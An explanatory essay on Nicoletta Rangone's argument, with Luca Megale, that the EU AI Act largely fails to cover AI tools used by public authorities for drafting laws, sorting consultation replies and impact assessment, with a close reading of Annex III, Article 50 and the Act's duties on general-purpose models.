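# Nicoletta Rangone on the EU AI Act and AI used in public rule-making

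## The AI Act's risk classes and Rangone's work on rule-making

Nicoletta Rangone, professor of administrative law at LUMSA University in Rome, argues that the European Union's AI Act largely leaves out the artificial intelligence that public authorities use to make rules. She means software that drafts bills, sorts replies to public consultations or estimates what a proposed measure will cost. In *Risks Without Rights?* (2025), she and her LUMSA colleague Luca Megale grant that the Act protects people better than earlier law did, but conclude that some dangers to democratic law-making "seem to have been forgotten".

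Law-making means the making of statutes by a parliament, including drafting and amending bills. Rule-making means the making of general binding rules by governments, agencies and regulators.

### How the Act sorts AI

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a law that applies directly in every member state. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A ministry or a parliament can be either. Their duties depend on the system's risk class, and the European Commission lists four classes.

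The Act's top risk class consists of nine practices that it bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Legislators added the ninth in 2026, a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the bans concerns rule-making, and Rangone does not want one that does, because she thinks a general prohibition would hold back useful innovation.

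Most of the Act's requirements concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already have to pass an assessment under EU law before sale, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Others are high-risk because of Annex III, which lists uses under eight headings: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Smuha and Yeung point out in *The European Union's AI Act* that a system falling under one of these headings is high-risk only if its use is expressly listed there. The heading on justice and democratic processes has two entries. One covers systems that help judges, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, to research and interpret facts and law. The other covers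 systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote.

A listed system can leave the high-risk class if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider must justify that conclusion, and a system that profiles individuals always stays in the class. Rangone and Megale use the same wording to define the harmless tier of their own three-tier scheme of uses.

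If a system stays in the high-risk class, its provider must run a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. The provider must also tell deployers how to interpret the output, make human oversight possible, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. None of these obligations apply yet to the uses in Annex III, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the starting date to 2 December 2027.

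The class below high-risk covers systems subject to transparency duties, which took effect in August 2026. People must be told that they are talking to a chatbot, providers must make generated content identifiable, and deployers must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. All other systems, such as spam filters and video games, have no duties of this kind, and the Commission places the vast majority of AI now used in the EU in this bottom class. The class is defined only as whatever the higher classes don't list, so it includes uses that legislators never considered as well as those they examined and thought harmless. Rangone alleges that legislators overlooked the use of AI in public rule-making.

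General-purpose AI models fall outside the four risk levels, which apply only to AI systems, as the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes in *Risk levels*. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many distinct tasks, but it needs further parts, such as an interface, to become a system. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these advanced models must also evaluate them, test how they withstand deliberate attack, reduce any "systemic" risks and keep them secure.

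The Commission's 2021 draft did not cover such models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added modest provisions in late 2022, while ChatGPT was drawing attention, and the European Parliament asked for more demanding ones in June 2023. Smuha and Yeung count the resulting provisions as a fifth tier. Rangone and Megale see the episode as early evidence that classes drawn up in advance go out of date.

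Parliament and Council decided in advance, in the text of the Act, which uses are dangerous. The Commission may add uses to Annex III, but only under the eight existing headings; a ninth would require a revision of the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's law on personal data, instead leaves the judgement of risk to the body that handles the data, which must identify the dangers of its own processing and choose measures to match. If a ministry buys software to group ten thousand replies to a consultation, the GDPR requires it to consider how its handling of names and opinions could affect the people who replied, while the AI Act requires it to check whether the use is on the list. Megale draws this contrast in his part of the 2025 article, and Rangone takes it up in her conclusion, where she attributes the gap to the lack of a "bottom-up" analysis of risk.

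The contrast needs some softening, because providers of high-risk systems do assess concrete risks under the Act, as do the public bodies that Article 27 covers. But those assessments all start from the Act's list, and a provider's own judgement can only take a listed system out of the high-risk class, not bring an unlisted one in. It is also not obvious that more self-assessment would protect people better. Smuha and Yeung, who are if anything harsher on the Act than Rangone, object that it already leaves critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight, and they think the exit from Annex III weakens protection that was already limited. A ministry assessing its own consultation software would likewise have a conflict of interest, though a duty modelled on the GDPR's would at least require someone to consider the risks.

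### How a rule is made

Suppose a ministry learns of a run of carbon monoxide deaths in rented flats. Officials begin by defining the problem: how many deaths, from which appliances, and whether existing law deals with them. They then consult, publishing their plans and inviting landlords, tenants, alarm makers and anyone else to comment. In the United States this is called notice and comment. Commenting became easier when consultations moved online. Rangone (2023), in *Artificial intelligence challenging core state functions*, describes consultations that bring in more comments than officials can manage, with the extra comments coming from well-organised firms rather than from citizens or very small businesses.

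Consultation feeds into the regulatory impact assessment, in which officials compare the likely effects of the available options before anyone adopts the rule. For the flats, the options might be to do nothing, to run an information campaign, or to require an alarm wherever there is a gas boiler. Part of the assessment is calculating costs. The "standard cost model", a common method for pricing paperwork, multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly cost of labour, the number of people who must do it and the number of times a year they do it. If 200,000 landlords each spend half an hour a year on a certificate, at €30 an hour, the paperwork costs them €3 million a year altogether.

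Much of the assessment requires judgment, and Rangone's view of what AI can do in it depends on this. Officials have to decide how deep the analysis should go, whether to weigh costs against benefits in money or score the options on several criteria, and which option is preferable overall when one protects jobs or the environment but harms competition. The finished assessment does not bind the decision-maker, but it forms part of the stated reasons for the rule even when the decision goes against it. Rangone therefore wants its data to be open and its findings to be explainable and replicable. She also wants it to show causation, not just correlation.

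Drafters turn the chosen option into legal text. They still choose between solutions as they write, although lawyers long regarded drafting as a mere skill. For example, they may have to decide whether a houseboat counts as a flat, or whether the landlord must test the alarm or only install it. If the rule is a statute, members of parliament can then amend it, and their changes may not go through the kind of assessment that the original proposal did. Rangone and Megale note that at EU level, Parliament and Council have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary".

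Some years later, someone should check whether the rule worked and whether it still fits with the rest of the law. Rangone points to an old difficulty, which is that the regulator who promoted a rule is often in charge of revising or repealing it and is inclined to judge it favourably.

Consultation, impact assessment and the review of existing rules are the main tools of what the EU calls "better regulation", and the Commission keeps a long "toolbox" of guidance on them for its officials. Administrative lawyers, who study how public authorities reach decisions, are interested in these tools because they largely determine whom an authority hears, what evidence it relies on and what reasons it gives. Their use leaves few traces in the finished rule, so someone reading the rule on alarms cannot tell whether an official ever read the tenants' replies.

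### Rangone's route to the AI Act

Rangone came to AI from this field. In 2022 she published *Diritto amministrativo effettivo* with Guido Corso and Maria De Benedetto, an introduction to what they call effective administrative law. Its aim is rules, and decisions applying them, that achieve their purpose with as little burden as possible and without unwanted effects. They argue that much law falls short of this because legislators draft it loosely and without regard to how the administration is organised, inspectors do not enforce it, and officials apply it late or defensively.

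She also holds a professorship in the EU's approach to better regulation under Jean Monnet, an EU programme for teaching and research on European integration. She sits on Italy's Regulatory Impact Assessment Nucleus and directs SUSTAIN-AI-REG, a Jean Monnet centre on sustainable AI for regulation. This background helps explain why she does not oppose AI in rule-making. Software that can process every comment in a consultation could make better regulation work as its advocates hoped, but she worries that the same software could undermine it without anyone noticing.

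A short essay of December 2022 warned that a "regulatory reboot" could not neglect AI. The 2023 article traces AI through the whole life of a rule, because scholars of drafting, parliaments and regulation hardly read one another, and observes near its end that no EU law then existing or pending specifically addressed AI for legislation or regulation. In *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI*, a book chapter finished in May 2024, Rangone and Megale (2024) go through the Act's risk classes looking for safeguards for these uses and find few that clearly apply. The 2025 article, in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, tightens the chapter's argument and examines what protection is still possible under the Act as it stands. Rangone (2026), in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, an essay that The Regulatory Review published on 10 March, surveys the EU's whole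 approach to AI and warns in one sentence that tools for law-making "may evade scrutiny altogether".

Both works with Megale state who wrote what. In the chapter, Rangone wrote the sections on consultation, on impact assessment and on simplifying and evaluating existing law. Megale wrote those on drafting, on machine-readable rules and on the interpretation of the Act, and the two wrote the opening and closing sections together. The acknowledgments of the 2025 article credit Rangone with Parts II (the risks of the various uses) and V (the conclusions), and Megale with Parts I (the introduction), III (the analysis of the Act) and IV (the possible ways forward). In both works, therefore, Megale wrote the detailed legal argument that the Act misses these uses, though Rangone co-signed it and has repeated its conclusion in her own work. The account of the harms is mostly Rangone's. The three-tier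 scheme is harder to attribute, since it first appears in a section of the chapter that Megale wrote and then organises Rangone's Part II of the article.

In the 2025 article, Rangone and Megale look for what guidelines, voluntary codes and national rules could still add to the AI Act, rather than proposing a new Act. In the introduction, Megale takes the existing framework, and the process that led to it, "as given". Rangone explains in the conclusion that it makes little sense to design a new method of assessing risk, because the Union has put so much time and political effort into the present text that nobody would now carry out such a method.

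## Which uses of AI in rule-making she considers risky

In a 2025 article with Megale, Rangone sorts uses of AI into three tiers by how close they come to the decision about what a rule says. A core use is directly part of deciding what a law or rule says. A quasi-core use is on the border between taking part in that decision and supporting the people who make it. An ancillary use is assistive and does not affect the legislative or regulatory function. The tiers classify uses rather than products, so the same language model can fall into any of the three, depending on whether an official asks it to write a clause, group amendments or type up a meeting. Rangone uses the tiers to work out how much protection each use needs.

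### Core uses: drafting and searching existing law

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, approved an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The Argentine Chamber of Deputies is developing a tool for drafting bills, and the European Commission may add language models to LEOS, its software for editing legislation. Rangone also lists Lawmaker and AT4AM, which help the British, Scottish and European parliaments prepare amendments. These two programs probably don't belong on her list, because in 2023 she had described them as digitalisation, a step short of AI.

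Rangone fears that AI could introduce errors, since a new rule has to fit into a large system of other rules and social values that software can hardly account for without human help. She also fears that drafters could lose their independent judgment. For example, the drafter of a rule on carbon monoxide alarms has to decide whether a houseboat counts as a flat. If software supplies a fluent clause that already leaves houseboats out, the drafter may never notice the choice. Amendments worry Rangone most, because the Italian Parliament often approves them in blocks and nobody has to assess their impact first. In 2023 she endorsed the view that machine drafts would be very rough. Models have improved a great deal since then, so errors are less likely, but the loss of judgment is probably more likely because people have less reason to question a good draft.

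Legislators can also use software to obstruct lawmaking. In their 2024 chapter, Rangone and Megale report that two Italian senators presented 82 million amendments produced by an algorithm, a case they take from a 2022 article by the Italian scholar A. Cardone. Reading them all at one second each would take more than two and a half years nonstop. Producing them does not require a language model, since a short program can turn one amendment into millions by changing punctuation or swapping synonyms.

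Searching existing law for overlaps and outdated rules is also a core use. The Australian Office of Impact Analysis has experimented with using AI for this. In the United States, the RegExplorer tool searches for burdensome, ineffective or obsolete regulations, and the Department of Transportation uses QuantGov to estimate the total regulatory load. In Rangone's example, this goes wrong when an algorithm counts obligations but ignores the provisions that lift or limit them. An exemption for flats without a gas boiler makes the alarm rule lighter, but such an algorithm would miss this. If landlords had to file a form to claim the exemption, the algorithm would even add to its count.

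Bias for or against regulation can enter through the software's instructions, because whoever commissions it decides what counts as a burden. A ministry that wants fewer rules can have it search existing rules for costs but not benefits. Rangone notes that such a review includes no consultation in which the results could be challenged. Her most serious example is the repeal of affirmative action provisions, which could violate the right to non-discrimination.

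When software flags a rule, people still have to repeal it, and Rangone considers the usual procedures an important safeguard. But she doubts that they would catch many mistakes, because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. She also thinks these tools could reduce the old problem of regulators reviewing rules that they themselves promoted.

### Core uses: sorting consultation replies

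Rangone counts the sorting of consultation replies as core because it directly affects what decision-makers learn, and because consultation is where public authorities and private parties meet. The Commission uses a tool called DORIS+ for this, which she describes in her 2024 chapter with Megale. It collects replies from the Commission's survey and feedback websites, separates those that contain text from those that only answer closed questions, and counts the latter. It divides the texts into batches of 1,000, or of ten if they have attachments to translate, identifies the language and translates everything into English. Another system then detects similar key phrases, names and topics, and labels the attitude of each text as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Officials see the results in interactive charts.

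An error at one step carries over to the next, so if the translation loses a "not", the later steps work from the wrong text. Software could label a tenant's angry comment about a death in the flat next door "negative" even though she wants the rule. Rangone herself is concerned that biased training data may give some regions and their industries more weight, that broad categories hide the detail of complex opinions, and that people who learn how the sorting works may write their replies to exploit it. In 2023 she added that software might ignore comments that do not use the standard language of policy-making. That would mainly hurt citizens and very small firms, whom consultations already struggle to reach.

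She also fears that bad grouping could make a minority opinion look like the majority view. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 replies on the alarm rule oppose it, 300 support it and 100 take no position. The opponents use their own words, and the software splits them into six groups of 100, one each for objections to the cost, false alarms, the deadline, the paperwork, the fines and the overlap with gas inspections. The supporters all send the same template from a campaign website, so they form a single group of 300. A chart ordered by size then shows support at the top, above six smaller groups of objections. An official in a hurry could take support for the leading view, although opponents outnumber supporters by two to one.

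A closed question asking whether people support the rule would reveal the mistake. Merging identical replies would not solve the problem, because it would distort the result in the opposite direction. Rangone warned in 2023 that software may exclude the comments of a mass campaign or count them as one, and in this example 300 supporters would count as one reply against 600. Officials should decide how much weight a template letter deserves, but they may not realise that the software's settings already determine this.

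### Quasi-core and ancillary uses

Italy and Brazil use AI to group amendments with similar wording, and the Italian Senate hopes this will help it detect large numbers of near-identical ones. But similar wording can have very different effects. One amendment might provide that the landlord "must" test the alarm and another that the landlord "may" test it. If staff treat the second as a duplicate of the first, parliament could overlook a proposal to make the test optional. People review and approve the groups, which limits the risk if they read the amendments and not just the labels.

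Impact assessment is the other main quasi-core use. Rangone's 2024 chapter describes two pilots. The German Federal Statistical Office wants to identify the passages of a draft law that change compliance costs. To do this, it trains a model on the texts of laws and its database of their compliance costs since 2012. It is also trying to speed up the cost estimates. A simplified procedure already exists for annual costs to business of up to €100,000, and the Office hopes to extend it to citizens, public authorities and one-off costs, testing methods such as neural networks and decision trees.

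In Portugal, a deep-learning system identifies duties to provide information in legal texts so that officials can estimate their cost with the standard cost model. Rangone reports that it successfully highlighted the relevant paragraphs and might improve with more laws to train on. In 2023 she was less enthusiastic about using AI for this kind of work, writing that people with a calculator could easily do it.

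Rangone sees reliance on the past as the only inherent risk of using AI for limited tasks such as collecting data, mapping existing rules and quantifying burdens. A model trained on the costs of earlier laws has few examples of new kinds of business or new dangers, so it may underestimate both. It may also miss changes in behaviour, such as landlords removing their gas boilers in response to the alarm rule. The risks grow if AI also weighs advantages against disadvantages. Rangone wants people to decide how much a human life or clean air should count.

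Most of Rangone's examples of ancillary uses are routine. The Estonian parliament uses speech recognition to produce verbatim records, the US Department of Labor transcribes internal meetings, and Spain and the EU institutions use automatic translation. In France, a language model called LLaMandement summarises legislative proposals for meetings between ministries and for parliamentary sessions. She thinks such systems could make institutions less efficient if they worked badly, but are unlikely to affect fundamental rights directly.

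### Uses that don't fit neatly

Rangone and Megale have put translation in different tiers. In a section of their 2024 chapter that Megale wrote, it is quasi-core, because lost nuances can lead to conflicting interpretations of a law. In Rangone's part of the 2025 article it is ancillary, and she does not explain the change. Each label suits some translations. A mistake in the subtitles of a senator's speech in Basque is a nuisance, but a mistake in one of the 24 official language versions of an EU regulation could change what people believe the law requires of them.

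Summaries are harder to accept as ancillary. A minister who receives two pages on a long bill may read nothing else, so whatever the software leaves out may play no part in the decision. The 2024 chapter contains much the same argument about a tool that selects news for members of the Austrian parliament. Members may trust its selection too much, and it may favour certain sources or oversimplify the problem a law should address, even though it looks ancillary. The same concerns apply at least as strongly to LLaMandement, which summarises the proposals themselves.

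The upper boundary, between quasi-core and core uses, is also unclear. The chapter puts the Australian search for overlapping rules under impact assessment, which makes it quasi-core, while the article puts it under core uses. Consultation, a core use, is part of impact assessment, and Rangone accepts that the same concerns apply there. Rangone and Megale say that classification should depend on a case-by-case assessment of risk. That is sensible, but it means that the tiers are only a first guess at how dangerous a use is and can't replace such an assessment.

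### What has gone wrong, and how accurate the tools are

Most of these harms are predictions, and Rangone usually words them that way. The 82 million amendments are a reported abuse. In Porto Alegre, the known problem is that the council was unaware who or what had written its ordinance; neither the chapter nor the article mentions any defect in the text. The costliest failure in the chapter, Robodebt, involved applying rules rather than making them. This Australian scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose own reports did not match. It led to a settlement of more than A$1.8 billion.

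There is now some measurement of consultation tools, much of it by the British government teams that build them. The first step was to ask people what they thought of the idea. The UK Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) describes three workshops, in London, Newport and Glasgow, with 71 members of the public. Researchers also interviewed ten citizens who had replied to a consultation or written to a public authority, and nine senior people from transport organisations. The Department gives the total as 91, although these figures add up to 90. Workshop participants saw a demonstration of ChatGPT, discussed how AI might analyse consultation replies and draft letters, and recorded their views at the beginning and the end.

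Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing replies, but less so with it drafting letters, which they thought required empathy. They worried that it would misread sarcasm, slang, poor spelling and long answers that make several points, though some said people misread these too. They also worried, as Rangone does, that civil servants would become complacent and stop checking properly. Several of the transport organisations doubted that faster analysis would achieve much, because in their experience the delays came from ministers deciding how to respond. The study was too small to establish how common these worries are.

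The Department then built a tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), several language models propose themes, officials check the list against a random sample of replies, and the models then vote on which themes each reply contains. The evaluators measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the tool's themes are right) and recall (how many of the right themes it finds):

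F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds "cost" and "paperwork" in a reply and the tool finds only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

When analysts worked without seeing the tool's answers, the tool found about 75% of their themes and scored 0.75 for assigning themes to replies. In live consultations, where people saw and corrected its answers, the figures rose to 90% and 0.93. Automation bias may explain part of the difference, but the two tests used different questions, and a person may reasonably accept an answer she would not have chosen herself. Having people check the list of themes seems to matter a great deal. The Department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models both generated the themes and assigned them, and the best score against human analysis was only 0.45.

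A second British tool, Consult, belongs to the government's Incubator for AI. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 replies. The tool scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process, but taking this comparison at face value would be an overstatement.

 

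The reviewers saw the tool's answers before giving their own, and the median check took 19 seconds. Two people who edit the same answer separately will often end up closer to it than to each other. The two scores also come from different phases, and experts commented on the list of themes between those phases.

Replies from an organised campaign were harder. In the first phase, the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored about 0.86, which suggests the result depends heavily on how the test is set up.

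Neither evaluation found the kind of bias it tested for. The Department saw no systematic difference in accuracy between demographic groups. Consult's reviewers changed the themes of 27.0% of replies from people who reported a disability and 27.6% of replies from those who did not. The Incubator tested only for disability, so its results do not address Rangone's concern about favouring particular regions and industries.

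The tools may improve participation in one respect, because the Department's tool processes every reply, whereas human analysts sometimes read only a sample of the replies to a large consultation. The Department also estimates that the tool cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50–70%.

None of these scores concern drafting or impact assessment, and even for consultations they don't capture the problem in the invented example. All 1,000 replies there are in the right group, so the software could have a perfect F1 score and the chart could still mislead the official. The Department's guidance advises analysts to describe themes in broad terms instead of exact percentages, because the people who reply to a consultation are not a representative sample. This offers some protection, but "a dominant view was" would still be wrong if the official applied it to the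 300 supporters.

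## Whether the AI Act leaves these uses uncovered

In Part III of Rangone and Megale's 2025 article, Megale points out that Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes neither law-making nor rule-making. The duties for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to these uses. Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties, but Megale doubts that they cover drafting tools, and they exempt text that a person has reviewed. The duties on general-purpose models could fill part of the gap, but an authority may avoid them by building its own software.

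Rangone wrote this before the European Commission explained its reading of Article 50 in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), and before legislators amended the Act. The main point still stands, but several supporting points need correcting. In most cases the Act is somewhat stricter than Rangone thought, and in one it is more lenient.

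### Annex III and the duties that depend on it

The closest heading in Annex III is justice and democratic processes, but its entry on democracy, which the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* discusses, is limited to elections and referendums. A parliamentary vote on a bill is neither, so the entry does not cover software that shapes the bill.

The European Commission's service desk for the Act says the entry on justice includes software that drafts judgments. A system that drafts a ruling on one landlord's fine for a missing carbon monoxide alarm is therefore high-risk, while a system that drafts the decree creating the fine for all landlords is not. The service desk says systems under this heading are high-risk because of their possible effects on democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial, though only the last of these is specific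 to courts.

Other headings have only a marginal bearing on rule-making. In their 2024 chapter, Rangone and Megale discuss statutes turned into computer code. Megale notes that such code may fall under the heading on essential services if it is used to decide who receives a public benefit, though the high-risk step is then applying the rule rather than making it. The Commission's consultation software labels replies as positive or negative, but this does not count as emotion recognition under the Act. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and a typed reply is not biometric data.

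The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act's deadlines, definitions, bans and supervision, but did not add law-making to Annex III.

Megale is therefore right that the high-risk duties don't apply. Without them, no provider has to manage the risks of a drafting or consultation tool, check its training data, document it, keep logs, correct faults, report serious incidents or meet the Act's specific requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. Megale considers human oversight the most important loss, and Article 14 supports him. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias, which Rangone fears in an official who reads a chart of consultation replies. If software splits the opponents of the alarm rule into six small groups, a log of how it did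 so would help them show what went wrong.

Losing the fundamental rights impact assessment matters less than it may seem. A public body carrying one out must describe who could be affected, what could harm them and how people will supervise the system. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts this with data protection law, under which an outside authority can halt a plan whose risks are unacceptable, and calls the AI Act's assessment "far less of a red light". Data protection law still applies to consultation tools.

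Part III does not discuss Article 4, the duty on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in every risk class. Training staff is an obvious way to reduce automation bias. Until 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. According to the preamble of the amending law, they now have to take measures to support its development, which is an easier duty to meet. The amending law also lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect bias. A ministry could use this permission to check whether its software misreads one group's replies more often than another's, but it is not required to do so.

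### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Megale asks whether a program that drafts laws or groups amendments "interacts" with anyone, and hopes for a broad reading. In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the European Commission has since defined interaction as a two-way exchange. The person may be a professional, so an official chatting with a drafting assistant counts. This helps very little, because the provider has to inform only the official, who almost certainly knows already, and the Act waives the notice where the use of AI is obvious. The landlords whom the decree will bind never interact with the assistant. The Commission also excludes translation, transcription and decision-support tools that only display results, which would include most software for sorting amendments.

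Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. On the Commission's reading, this duty covers only some of Rangone's consultation tools. It applies to a program that summarises data, but not to one that extracts and structures data for internal analysis. The output of a program that sorts 1,000 replies into groups therefore needs no mark unless the program also writes a paragraph on each group.

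Megale also asks when a system does more than assist with "standard editing", which is exempt. The European Commission draws the limit at changes that affect a text's meaning, style or intent. Correcting a comma in the alarm decree would be standard editing, but changing a single word, so that "the landlord must test the alarm" becomes "may test", would not. A separate exception for internal business documents covers only strictly technical output that stays within the organisation, so a ministry could hardly use it for a draft decree. Marking is still of doubtful practical value, because a mark stored in a file's metadata disappears when an official pastes the clause into another document.

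The public is more likely to benefit from Article 50(4). It requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A published summary of consultation replies easily fits this description. A decree is harder to classify because it is meant to bind people, although publishing it also tells them what the law is. The Commission counts democratic processes and public administration as matters of public interest, but none of its examples is a legal act. Megale left this question open in 2025, and it remains unresolved.

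The duty has an exemption, which the 2025 article describes wrongly. Rangone and Megale write that either human review or editorial responsibility would excuse a ministry from labelling. The Act requires both, as Megale had written in the 2024 chapter. A minister always bears responsibility for a decree, so if that alone were enough, ministries would never have to label one.

The European Commission also requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving quick approval is not enough, and any substantive change by AI after the final sign-off cancels the exemption. If the ministry's lawyers approve the alarm decree on Monday and an official has the assistant rewrite the section on fines on Tuesday, the ministry has to review the decree again or label it.

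This correction does not answer Megale's deeper objection, made in the chapter, that the exemption relies too much on human review given how easily people defer to a machine. A reviewer can examine every clause and still fail to notice that the draft omits houseboats. The Commission's description of a proper review also does not require reviewers to know that AI wrote the text. If Porto Alegre had been in the EU, a careful reading by the city council's legal staff might have exempted its ordinance from labelling without the council members knowing that AI wrote it.

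### One ministry, two drafting tools

Suppose the ministry first drafts its alarm decree with a commercial chatbot whose seller also developed the underlying model. The company has all the duties of a model provider, including those on systemic risk if the model is among the most capable. As provider of the chatbot, it must also build in the notice to users and mark the generated text. The ministry, as deployer, must take measures on AI literacy and, if Article 50(4) covers decrees, label the text unless someone has reviewed it properly. Neither the company nor the ministry has to test whether the chatbot drafts law well.

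Next, the ministry buys access to the same model and builds its own drafting program around it. The European Commission treats a public authority that develops a system for its own use as a provider, so the ministry is now both provider and deployer, and it takes over responsibility for the notice and the marking.

Megale thinks the ministry would take on many more of the developer's duties. The Act calls a body that integrates a model into its own system a "downstream provider", and from this he concludes that authorities using a model as powerful as the one behind ChatGPT would have the same obligations as its developer. This makes the Act sound stricter than it is. A downstream provider is a provider of a system, whereas the duties to evaluate and test fall on providers of models. The term mainly benefits the ministry, since the developer must give documentation to those who build on its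 model. The gap Megale identifies is therefore wider than he suggests, because the developer has to test the model for systemic risks but nobody has to test the ministry's program.

Further training does not change this in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a body that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and the ministry trains it on another billion tokens of national statutes. If each token takes about the same computing power, the ministry has used one fifteen-thousandth of the original total, and the threshold is 5,000 times higher. A ministry could become the provider more easily by choosing a model whose developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. The duties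 then pass to whoever builds the model into a system for the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Finally, the ministry could train a model from scratch. Megale argues that it would then probably escape the model duties altogether. Those duties begin when a model is placed on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry working for itself only "puts into service" what it builds. He relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. But under the same recital, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A decree that imposes alarms and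 fines does affect rights, though the ministry could reply that the decree affects them, not the model.

For large models, then, Megale's loophole is narrower than he suggests, and for small ones it hardly matters, because the duties on general-purpose models would not apply to them anyway. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 floating-point operations of training as a threshold for general-purpose models. A small model that only drafts clauses would be unlikely to qualify.

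Megale points to another exemption, for open-source software, which authorities often develop so that others can reuse it. This exemption is also narrower than the article's main text implies. It covers only systems released under a free and open licence, so a program that the ministry keeps on its own servers does not qualify merely because its components are open. Article 50 still applies to the systems it covers after their release, as Megale acknowledges in a footnote, so an openly released tool for summarising bills would still have to mark its summaries. The exemption matters more for a program that only groups amendments, since releasing it could remove even the literacy duty.

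### Powers to intervene and complaints

Article 79 lets national authorities investigate AI systems "presenting a risk". In her conclusion, Rangone takes this to exclude law-making and rule-making. She relies in a footnote on a definition in the EU's 2019 regulation on product surveillance, which refers to interests protected by the Union's product laws. Article 79 uses that definition but expressly applies it to risks to fundamental rights. An authority with good reason to think that a consultation tool discriminates could therefore open an evaluation, whether or not Annex III lists the tool.

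The evaluation would probably not lead to any action. Under Article 79, the authority checks whether the system complies with the Act and orders corrections if it does not, but almost no duties apply to such a tool. Article 82 allows intervention against a system that complies but is still dangerous, but only if it is high-risk. Rangone reads the definition too narrowly, but she is nearly right that the Act leaves these uses uncovered.

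The Act also gives people affected by a rule little recourse. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A tenant could do this if a ministry published an AI-written summary of the consultation without reviewing or labelling it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it cannot reopen the consultation or annul the decree. The tenant has no grounds for complaint under the Act if the software simply put her reply in the wrong group.

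Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in a decision. It applies only to decisions that significantly affect the individual concerned and rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. A decree that applies to all landlords meets neither condition. Anyone who wants to overturn it must challenge the decree itself in court, on the grounds available under ordinary law.

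### Which rights are missing

In the abstract of their 2024 chapter, Rangone and Megale name three sets of rights at risk: non-discrimination and fairness, transparency, and the right to be heard, as part of the right to good administration. In her conclusion to the 2025 article, Rangone keeps the first two and replaces the right to be heard with "democratic and pluralistic process for enacting laws". She takes these from ethics guidelines that a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019, so the list mixes enforceable rights with broader principles.

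Non-discrimination is the strongest item. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it, and Rangone's example of software that leads to the repeal of affirmative action provisions shows how a tool could threaten it. But the right still applies when the AI Act does not cover the tool, and a court can review a discriminatory repeal no matter who or what suggested it. Without the Act's coverage, people lose the precaution of having someone check for discrimination beforehand and the records that would help them prove it later. The same is true of transparency. Laws on access to documents may entitle a citizen to see the files on a consultation, but those files will not show how the software grouped the replies if nobody logged it.

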